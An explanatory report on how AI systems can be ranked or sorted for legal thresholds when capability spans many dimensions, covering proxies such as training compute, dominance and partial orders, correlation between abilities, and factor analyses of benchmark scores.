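# Ranking AI systems when capability has many dimensions: partial orders and single-number thresholds

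## What does it mean to rank AI systems, and why would a law need to?

Ranking AI systems means putting them in order from less to more advanced. Buyers do this when they choose a product, and testing companies publish rankings to help them. Legislators need rankings because several laws place duties only on the developers of the most advanced systems, and somebody has to decide which systems those are. This is hard because an AI system has many abilities, and a system that leads on one often trails on another.

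Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are two of the strongest public models of November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, ranks Fable 5.2 first overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 also leads on hard physics problems, factual knowledge and a broad exam of reasoning. Astra leads at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 points from human graders, against 1271) and on a test of understanding and acting in the physical world (79 against 75). Because each model leads on some tests, it is unclear which is more advanced.

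The overall score does not settle the ranking, because it is an index, a single number computed from several others, and someone has to choose which ones go in. Artificial Analysis (2026) computes its index from nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Neither the 3D test nor the robotics test is among the nine, so Astra's leads on those two don't raise its overall score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) instead used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. They ranked Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering.

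The predecessors of these two releases, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were split in the same way. They scored 166 and 164 overall on the index of the research group Epoch AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Each model is ahead of the other on some dimension, meaning an ability that testers score separately, so the pair is usually called "incomparable". Anyone who wants a single winner must first decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to software engineering.

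### Scale, capability and risk

AI systems are hard to rank partly because calling one more "complex" than another may mean that it is bigger, that it can do more, or that it could do more harm. In this report, these properties are called scale, capability and risk. Ranking systems by one of them may give a different order than ranking by another.

Scale is the easiest to define. A modern AI model is, in effect, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the formula, compares the output with what the developers want, and slightly adjusts the parameters so that the next output comes closer. All of this is arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. The totals for the largest models are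 so big that legislators write them as powers of ten. Some rules use the figure 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

Even scale can be measured in more than one way, though. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a model with half the parameters and twice the data needs about the same compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "dense" models, which use all their parameters, from "sparse" models, which use only a small subset at a time. A sparse model can therefore have far more parameters than a dense one and still take fewer operations to train. Published facts about scale also tend to be incomplete. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, an OpenAI vice-president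 told reporters that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. An outsider cannot convert that number into a FLOP count without knowing which chips they were, how long they ran and how busy they were.

Running a trained model also takes arithmetic. The operations it uses to answer or act are its inference compute, and developers now let users raise or lower this with an "effort" setting. At higher effort, a model generally works through a problem at greater length before it answers. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with the same parameters and training compute, scored 46 at its lowest setting and 53 at its highest on the version of the index then in use, while the cost per task rose from $0.82 to $3.26. Claude Fable 5.1 ranged from 47 to 53, so either model could rank higher, depending on the settings. Artificial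 Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the newer Fable 5.2, at its top setting, produced 275 million tokens (fragments of words) during the index's tests, against a median of about 73 million for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task.

Capability is what a system can do, and the standard way to measure it is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In Epoch AI's current index, one benchmark has 70 scientific research tasks for a model to carry out on a computer, another has 1,000 exam questions, and a third grades changes to software by whether its maintainers would accept them. A high score is evidence of ability on similar tasks, but it doesn't establish how well a model will do other work. Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none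 of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

Risk is the harm that a system could cause, taking into account how likely that harm is. It depends partly on capability, since a model that cannot find software vulnerabilities is not much help to a hacker, but also on the safeguards around the model, who has access to it and what they use it for. For example, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two models share one base model. Fable 5 has conservative safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 drops those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and goes only to a small group of partners. They would rank equally by scale but not by risk, and it is not obvious which is riskier, because Mythos 5 would do more for an attacker who got hold of it but Fable 5 has far more users.

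Their successors score almost the same on tasks that rarely trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on the scientific research benchmark. But many questions about biology or cybersecurity never reach Fable 5.2, because a safeguard flags them and sends them to a weaker model.

Conversely, a system trained on a certain kind of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For example, a model for designing proteins might fail every question about law or history. A ranking by general ability would put it near the bottom, even if it could design toxins.

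### What a rule-maker needs from a measure

Suppose a legislature wants to put safety duties on the AI systems most likely to do serious damage. Ideally it would measure the risk directly. Some fields come close to this. US law, for example, limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure the lead, which is the hazard itself. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model this directly, so the legislature has to use a proxy, a quantity it measures in place of the one it cares about.

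A good proxy should track the risk and be available early, because a developer who learns only after release that a law covers its model cannot go back and follow that law's rules on training data. The proxy should also be cheap to determine, both for the regulator and for the many developers who will turn out to be far from the threshold. Finally, it should be hard to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report came out of a request by California's governor, cite an earlier New York law on AI as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

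They compare four kinds of quantity that a law might use.

| Quantity | When it becomes available | Main weakness according to Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer, such as its headcount | At any time | Misses small firms with influential models; catches large firms that are only trying AI out |
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training | Leaves out how people distribute and use the model |
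| Results of capability or risk tests | After development | No agreement yet on which tests deserve trust |
| Number of users | After release | Developers may not know it, above all for models that anyone can download |

The measures most closely tied to harm are often available only after a model is released. The number of users, for example, directly affects how many people a faulty model can hurt, but no one can count them before release. Developers can budget training compute from the start, and fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, but it is a poor guide to what happens after release. Brundage and colleagues think this trade-off explains why legal thresholds so often rest on computing power, revenue or spending. These proxies are imperfect, but they are easier to administer and explain, and a company can predict which side of the threshold it will fall on.

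Test results are a possible compromise, since they come before release and concern what the model can actually do, but they are easy to dispute. The same trained model has a different score at each effort setting, and a developer near the line would have good reason to argue for the lower one. Safeguards also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to an older, less capable model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened 100% of the time. A regulator would have to decide whether to use the score with safeguards, which is closer to what the public gets, or the score without them, which matters more if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model. Developers' own tables don't always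 compare like with like either. Anthropic notes under one of its cybersecurity comparisons that each company's scores come from different tasks.

Tests are still an option. Outsiders can repeat them, whereas checking a claim about training compute may require access to the data centre's records. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising and want governments to develop the capacity to use them. They advise that a law should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute may work best as a first filter, an easy way to identify developers who deserve a closer look.

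### Sorting asks for less than ranking

A law of this kind has to specify which systems it covers, but it doesn't have to identify the best one. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. US banking law, for example, treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as "systemically important" and supervises it more closely. It doesn't matter for this purpose which of two such banks is larger.

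A full ranking of ten AI systems has to settle the order of all 45 pairs. A rule that only sorts the systems into covered and not covered needs ten yes-or-no answers. If it covers four of them, 17,280 different rankings put those four at the top, and people who disagree about which of these rankings is right can still agree on the rule. A law may therefore never need to settle whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher, because any sensible rule aimed at the strongest general-purpose models covers both.

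A law can also sort systems into more than one list. A legislature worried about cyberattacks can sort systems by their results on finding software vulnerabilities, and if it wants to spare start-ups, it can exempt small companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that, by default, each threshold should suit the purpose of the duty attached to it. The lists don't need a common scale, and a system can be on one but not another.

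Hard cases remain, mostly near the threshold, where the choice of measure determines which systems the law covers. Brundage and colleagues describe the two possible errors. A false positive imposes a burdensome audit on a company whose risk does not justify it, and a false negative lets a dangerous system through with too little scrutiny. People differ in which error they would rather accept, so a small developer and a biosecurity official could agree on every fact about a model and still want the threshold in different places.

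It also matters whether the threshold is fixed. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition has the advantage of being based on capability rather than inputs, but it makes each system's status depend on the progress of all the others. If progress slows, last year's best system is nearly as good as this year's, so very few systems will match it. If progress speeds up, last year's best is easy to beat, and many systems will qualify. A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP does not move in this way, although what developers can achieve with that much compute changes over time.

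A sorting rule can hardly do without consistency. If it covers one system, it is hard to justify leaving out another that is at least as good at everything and better at something. How much this requirement limits the rule depends on how often one AI system compares to another in this way.

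## When is one system above another on every count, and how often does that happen?

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In an incomparable pair, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, neither system dominates the other.

We can compare any two people by height, so height gives a total order, which is a ranking where every pair can be compared. If we rank one person above another only when they are both taller and older, we can't compare every pair. A tall adult ranks above a small child, but neither a tall teenager nor a short pensioner ranks above the other, because the teenager is taller and the pensioner is older. An ordering that leaves some pairs incomparable is a partial order, and scores on several abilities usually produce one.

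Checking whether one system dominates another doesn't require deciding how many points in biology are worth one point in coding, because each dimension is compared separately. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, a study of country rankings, that stretching or squeezing the scale of any dimension doesn't change dominance, as long as higher scores stay higher. This is useful for AI benchmarks, where the step from 80% to 90% may be much harder than the step from 40% to 50%. Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998) mention in *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors* that planners often rely on dominance when they have several criteria and no agreement on which matter most.

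### Five invented systems

The five systems below are invented. Each has a score out of 100 in coding, biology and cyber (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software).

| System | Coding | Biology | Cyber | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| B | 80 | 75 | 85 | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| C | 70 | 55 | 65 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| D | 40 | 85 | 20 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
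| E | 35 | 50 | 18 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Five systems make ten pairs, and in six of them one system dominates the other. A and B each dominate both C and E, and C and D each dominate E, though D's lead over E in cyber is narrow. In the other four pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D, and C and D), one system is ahead in coding and the other in biology.

Treating incomparable systems as tied leads to contradictions. A and D are incomparable, and so are D and C. If both pairs were tied, A and C would have to be tied too, but A beats C on all three abilities.

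A system is maximal if no other system dominates it. Here A, B and D are maximal, and each leads on one ability, so no single system is best. D scores only 40 in coding and 20 in cyber, but it is maximal because no other system matches it in biology. A narrow specialist can therefore be maximal even when a good all-rounder like C is not.

The partial order still rules out 112 of the 120 possible rankings of the five systems. The other eight respect dominance, meaning that they never place a system below one that it dominates. E must come last. A and B must both come before C, which leaves two possible orders for those three, and D can go in any of the four positions around them. People who disagree about whether A, B or D belongs at the top can therefore agree that C is never in the top two.

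### Two kinds of error

A rule is upward-closed if, whenever it covers a system, it also covers every system that dominates that one. Of the 32 ways to choose which of the five systems to regulate, 11 are upward-closed, including covering none and covering all. Covering only A and B is upward-closed, as is covering only D, but covering C without B is not, because B dominates C.

Suppose a law covers every system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It covers A and C but not B, even though B beats C by 10 points in coding, 20 in biology and 20 in cyber. This is a reversal, which happens when a rule covers one system but leaves out another that dominates it.

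No weighting of the three abilities can justify this. B would still rank above C if legislators cared ten times as much about biology as about coding, or only about cyber. Foster and colleagues proved that if one item ranks above another under some weighting, the ranking holds under every other weighting exactly when the first item scores at least as high on every dimension. An item that scores at least as high on every dimension must have at least as high a weighted average. But if C were ahead of B on even one ability, somebody could put all the weight on that ability and rank C first.

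A reversal shows that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. If C is dangerous enough to regulate, B should be regulated too, but if B is safe enough to leave unregulated, regulating C burdens its developer needlessly.

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers A, B and C and leaves out D and E. This causes no reversal, because neither omitted system dominates a covered one. But D is 30 points ahead of C in biology, while C is ahead by 30 in coding and 45 in cyber. A legislator who cares equally about all three abilities would rather cover C, which averages 63 against D's 48. One who worries mainly about engineered viruses would rather cover D if biology gets more than five-ninths of the total weight (about 56%) and coding and cyber share the rest equally. Covering C and omitting D is therefore a weight-dependent error, meaning that it is an error given some priorities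 and a sensible choice given others.

Anyone can identify a reversal from the scores without deciding what the law should prioritise, and correcting it means changing which systems the law covers. More accurate scores will not settle a weight-dependent error, because people can agree on every score and still disagree about how much weight biology should get.

A bad ranking can also produce a rule with no reversals. Training compute ranks the five systems in the order A, C, B, E, D, which contradicts dominance twice, by placing C above B and E above D. A threshold causes a reversal only if it falls between the two systems in one of these pairs. The 10<sup>26</sup> line covers C but not B, and a line at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> would cover E but not D. The 10<sup>25</sup> line separates neither pair, so it produces no reversals.

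What counts as a reversal depends on which abilities are listed. If the law also covered persuasion, and C were more persuasive than B, then B would no longer dominate C, and whether omitting B was justified would depend on how the abilities were weighted. Adding a dimension can break dominance, but it can never make two incomparable systems comparable. This gives a threshold's critics an incentive to keep the list short and its defenders an incentive to lengthen it. There may also be reasons to exempt B other than ability, such as strong safeguards or very few users.

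### How quickly extra dimensions remove comparisons

One baseline for judging the six comparable pairs out of ten is the share expected if the abilities were independent, so that a system's coding score did not help predict its biology score.

If two systems are chosen at random and compared on d independent dimensions, each is equally likely to be ahead on any one dimension. The first dominates the second if it is ahead on all d, which happens with probability 2<sup>−d</sup>. The second is equally likely to dominate the first, so the two are comparable with probability 2<sup>1−d</sup>. This is a half for two dimensions, a quarter for three and one in 512 for ten. *From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores do not need to follow any particular distribution, provided that the dimensions are independent and the scores vary continuously,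 which rules out ties.

Several systems are also likely to be maximal, meaning that no other system dominates them. Suppose 100 systems have independent scores in coding and biology, and are ranked from best to worst at coding. Only higher-ranked systems can dominate a given system, since the lower-ranked ones are worse at coding. The tenth system, for example, is maximal if it has the best biology score of the first ten, which has a probability of 1/10. Adding up these probabilities for all 100 systems gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 maximal systems on average.

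With a third ability, the system ranked tenth on the first ability is maximal if none of the nine above it beats it on both of the others. The expected number of maximal systems among ten, on two abilities, is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. Dividing by ten gives the tenth system's chance of being maximal, about 0.29. Adding the chances for all 100 positions gives an expected total of about 14.3 maximal systems. Bai and colleagues credit Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel with the first general formula, in 1966, and give a recurrence for calculating the expected number for any number of abilities.

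| Independent dimensions | Share of pairs that are comparable | Expected number of maximal systems among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

As the number of independent dimensions, d, grows, dominance eventually disappears. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found where this happens for a large number of systems, n. There are about n<sup>2</sup> ordered pairs of systems, and in each pair the first system dominates the second with probability 2<sup>−d</sup>. The expected number of pairs with dominance therefore falls to about one when d is about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n, which is 13.3 for 100 systems. With 13 dimensions, only about 1.2 of the 4,950 possible pairings would be comparable on average. Testing more systems hardly helps, because doubling their number raises this threshold by only two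 dimensions.

If almost no system were above another on every count, a consistent law would be easy to write. Almost any set of covered systems would be upward-closed, meaning that it would include every system that is above one of its members on every count. But requiring consistency would then barely narrow the choice of which systems to cover, and nearly every objection to a threshold would be about how much weight to give each capability.

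### How correlation restores them

In practice, AI abilities are correlated. Better training methods, more data and more computing power tend to help with many tasks at once, so a system that is strong in coding is often strong in biology too. We have to measure how strong the correlation is, but we can work out in advance how often a given correlation would put one system above another on every count.

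Suppose coding and biology scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and the two are linked only by a correlation r. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect step. If we pick two systems and subtract one's scores from the other's, the gaps in coding and biology are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The systems are comparable if the two gaps have the same sign.

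A result known as Sheppard's theorem, which appears in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), gives the probability that both gaps are positive as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the angle in radians. Both gaps are equally likely to be negative, so the share of comparable pairs is twice this:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0, the probability that a pair is comparable is one-half, as before. It rises to 0.80 at r = 0.8 and 0.86 at r = 0.9. At r = 0.99, about one pair in 22 is still incomparable, so an almost perfect correlation does not produce a total order.

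If every pair of the three abilities has the same correlation r, a three-variable version of the theorem gives a probability of 1/4 + 3 arcsin(r)/(2π) that one of two systems is above the other on all three. The same assumption can be extended to ten abilities.

| Correlation between every two abilities | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 18% |
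| 0.8 | 80% | 69% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 78% | 61% |

Correlation between abilities makes the most difference when there are many dimensions. A correlation of 0.5 raises the share of comparable pairs by a third for two dimensions and about ninetyfold for ten. But even when ten abilities all correlate with each other at 0.8, more than half of all pairs of systems are incomparable.

Country rankings show the same effects in real data. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income, and Foster and colleagues compared 177 countries on all three using 2004 figures. Of the 15,576 pairs, 69.8% were comparable, far more than the 25% expected if the dimensions were independent. They measured the links between dimensions with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and found values of 0.55,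 0.58 and 0.66. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) sets out Greiner's relation, which for normal data converts these values into correlations of roughly 0.76 to 0.86. The countries are therefore close to the 0.8 row of the table, which gives 69% for three dimensions.

Two other indices had ten variables each and few comparable pairs, with 6.5% for an index of economic freedom and 1.5% for one of environmental performance. Merging the environmental variables into six raised the share to 4.2%, and merging them into two raised it to 47.4%, but merging only hides the variables' disagreements inside an average. Adding a variable makes a pair incomparable only if it disagrees with the existing variables about which member ranks higher. Foster and colleagues showed that adding exact copies of a variable therefore changes nothing. By the same reasoning, ten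 coding benchmarks that rank AI models identically count as one dimension for this purpose, while a single new benchmark that ranks them differently can make many pairs of models incomparable.

The two least correlated dimensions limit the share of pairs that can be comparable, because a pair that is not comparable on those two is not comparable overall. Foster and colleagues give the upper limit as (τ + 1)/2, where τ is the lowest Kendall's tau between any two dimensions. If the coding and biology rankings were unrelated, at most half of all pairs could be comparable, however strongly the other abilities were correlated. The five invented systems reach their limit. The coding and cyber rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs, but the coding and biology rankings agree on only six, and six pairs are comparable overall.

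Comparable pairs are rarer among the top countries than among all 177. Only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten countries with the highest index values were comparable. Norway is far ahead of a very poor country on every dimension, but rich countries differ so little overall that a small advantage on one dimension can keep one from dominating another. Laws aimed at frontier models also deal with a closely matched group at the top. If training compute tracks ability reasonably well, systems just above and just below a threshold will be close in ability, and most disputes about which is more capable will depend on how the dimensions are weighted. A reversal there would require one system to be better on every dimension despite being trained with less compute.

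### Missing scores and noisy scores

Placing one system above another on every count assumes that both have a score on every dimension. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for their own models. The collection covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks but contains only 10.3% of the possible scores, or about 15 per configuration. If developers had picked their benchmarks at random, two configurations would share fewer than two on average. They share more when developers favour the same popular tests, but most pairs still can't be compared on most benchmarks.

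Missing scores make systems look more comparable than they are. If two systems share only one benchmark, they are comparable whenever their scores differ. A system that leads on every shared benchmark could trail on one where a score is missing, and developers have little reason to publish results that make their own model look bad. Having one organization run all the tests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Artificial Analysis results that Lin and Lin used for comparison cover 605 configurations on 14 benchmarks and are 64.2% complete.

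Noise mostly has the opposite effect, making comparable systems look incomparable. D leads E in cyber by only 20 to 18, so a slightly luckier run for E would reverse their order on that test and make the pair incomparable. Each added dimension is another chance for this to happen. Suppose one system is better than another on ten abilities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of putting them in the wrong order. All ten tests will be right only about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, at least one test will be wrong, and a reader of the scores would wrongly conclude that the systems are incomparable.

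### How many rankings a partial order needs

Scores on three abilities give three rankings, and one system dominates another when it is ahead in all three. In the five-system example, dropping the cyber scores would leave the partial order unchanged. The coding ranking is A, B, C, D, E, and the biology ranking is D, B, A, C, E. These two agree on exactly the six comparable pairs and disagree on the other four. The cyber ranking is B, A, C, D, E, which differs from the coding ranking only in the order of A and B, and the coding and biology rankings already disagree on that pair.

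Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller studied the order dimension of partial orders in 1941. It is the smallest number of total orders such that one item is above another in the partial order exactly when it is above it in all of them. The order dimension for the five systems is two, since a single ranking would make every pair comparable. If there are no ties, the order dimension can't exceed the number of abilities tested, because the rankings by those abilities together determine the partial order.

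It can be as high as that number, though. Suppose ten strong generalists each have a different blind spot, and each of ten weaker systems beats a different generalist in that generalist's blind spot but loses to the other nine on everything. Each of these ten wins requires its own ranking, so nine rankings cannot recover the order.

A computer can quickly check whether an order dimension is at most two. For three or more, the problem is NP-complete, and exact answers can become impractical for a long list of systems. Order dimension also ignores the size of one system's lead over another. A two-point lead from a lucky run can require an extra ranking just as a forty-point lead can, so the order dimension of a set of benchmark results may be higher than the number of distinct abilities behind them.

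## How many dimensions do the measured abilities of AI models have?

Psychologists have an older way of counting dimensions that, unlike order dimension, accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. Since 2023, researchers have applied methods developed from this idea to AI models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests. Most have found one large dimension and perhaps a few small ones. Many pairs of models can be incomparable even when one dimension accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, so this finding doesn't guarantee that a single number could rank the models.

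### How to count dimensions in a table of scores

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. It first rescales each test's scores to have an average of zero and a variance of one, where variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Ten tests then have a total variance of ten. Next, it finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to one. This sum is the first component, and its variance divided by the number of tests is the share of the total variance it explains. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as tests.

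For two tests with a positive correlation r, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference and explains the rest. If coding and biology scores have a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%. The first measures how strong a model is overall, and the second measures whether it is better at coding or at biology.

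Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus a part specific to that test, which includes luck. Software then estimates the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. With two or more factors, no single set of weights is best, because an analyst can redistribute the weights among the factors without worsening the fit. Factor names such as "reasoning" are therefore the researchers' interpretation of which tests are grouped together.

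Neither method determines how many dimensions are real. In a common check called parallel analysis, researchers repeat the calculation on a table of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns, and keep only the dimensions that are larger than their random counterparts.

### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors fitted the scores poorly by standard measures, which is unsurprising with 29 models and 27 tasks. Instruction tuning, extra training in following requests, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) and negatively with language-modelling scores (−0.50). If the tuning caused these differences, it could make a model better at reasoning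 but worse at language modelling, and therefore incomparable with its earlier version.

Studies with more models found one dominant dimension. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component, a weighted average of all its tests, explained nearly 80%. The next two components, which emphasise mathematics and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

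Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor and a smaller one for specialist knowledge, reading and writing. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance, well below the earlier 85%. The drop may come from a different choice of tests. Near-copies of the same model probably don't explain it. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public sharing site and removed near-copies by three methods, and the resulting samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results.

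The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the right set for AI may be different.

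In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a principal component analysis of newer benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on agentic tasks such as operating a desktop computer, and its largest negative weights were on visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

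A large general component doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where such an ability exists and developers can only improve everything at once, from a "contingent" world, where skills are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. The difference matters to legislators because in the contingent world a developer could choose to build a model that excels at one dangerous skill and little else. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

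Studies from 2026 differ on the number of dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in scores from Artificial Analysis. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a follow-up to Epoch's work, scores each model on four skills instead of one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of largest dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
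| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | 31% and 17% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | One public leaderboard | 85% | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | About 17% for the next two |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% | One smaller factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% | One, borderline |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
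| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 7% for the next |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because factor analysis sets aside the variation peculiar to a single test and principal component analysis does not.

### Rescaled scores and repeated tests

The number of dimensions can also depend on the scale used for the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. With scores as plain percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation explained by the factors. Kearns then applied a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 80% to 90% counts twice as much as a rise from 40% to 50%. After this change, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the explained variation.

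Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflected model size, since bigger models did better at most tasks. Size does explain some of the correlation between tasks, which averaged 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the effect of size. But the dominant factor split in almost the same way whether or not the analysis included size, so the rescaling seems to have caused the split. Rescaling doesn't change whether one model dominates another, so exactly the same pairs of models were comparable whether the analysis found one dominant factor or two large ones.

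Adding coding benchmarks that duplicate existing ones makes the general component look stronger without making any more pairs of models comparable. Suppose nine coding tests give identical results and a tenth test, in biology, is unrelated to them. The first, general component explains 90% of the variance because nine of the ten columns are the same. But only half of all pairs of models are comparable, the same share as with one coding test and one biology test.

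### Why one large factor doesn't give a ranking

Even without repeated tests, many pairs of systems can be incomparable when the first component explains much of the variance. If any two of d tests have the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (d − 1)r)/d of the variance. For ten tests, this fraction can be compared with the previous section's shares of comparable pairs.

| Correlation between every two tests | Variance explained by first component | Share of pairs that are comparable |
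|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 61% |

A general component that explained 82% of the variance would be large by the standards of any of the studies above, yet more than half of all pairs of models would be incomparable. This is possible because most of the variance comes from pairs in which one model is much stronger than the other. Two closely matched models contribute little to the general component, even if each does better on half the tests.

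The range of models in the sample therefore makes a big difference. Suppose a model's score on each of ten tests is its general level plus a specific part, which reflects its strength or weakness on that test. The specific parts have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 points. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, the general level might have a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between tests is then 15²/(15² + 5²), or 0.9, and 61% of pairs are comparable. Among frontier models, the specific parts might vary just as much, but the general level by only 2.5 points. The correlation then falls to 0.2, the first component's share falls from 91% to 28%, and only about 4% of pairs are comparable.

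Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 across categories. If scores were normally distributed and all benchmarks equally correlated, a correlation of 0.73 would make about 77% of pairs of models comparable on two tests and 40% on ten. But some of these benchmarks include both old and new models, released from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

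The same would happen with people if a sample ran from five-year-olds to adults and nobody adjusted for age. The adults would score higher in reading, arithmetic and everything else, so the general factor would account for more of the variance. In human samples it usually accounts for 40 to 50%, according to Ilić and Gignac. The higher share in AI models may therefore partly reflect large differences in overall ability among the models studied.

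Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of five tests. Subtracting this trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. That share is still large, so models that scored well for their release date on one test tended to do so on the others.

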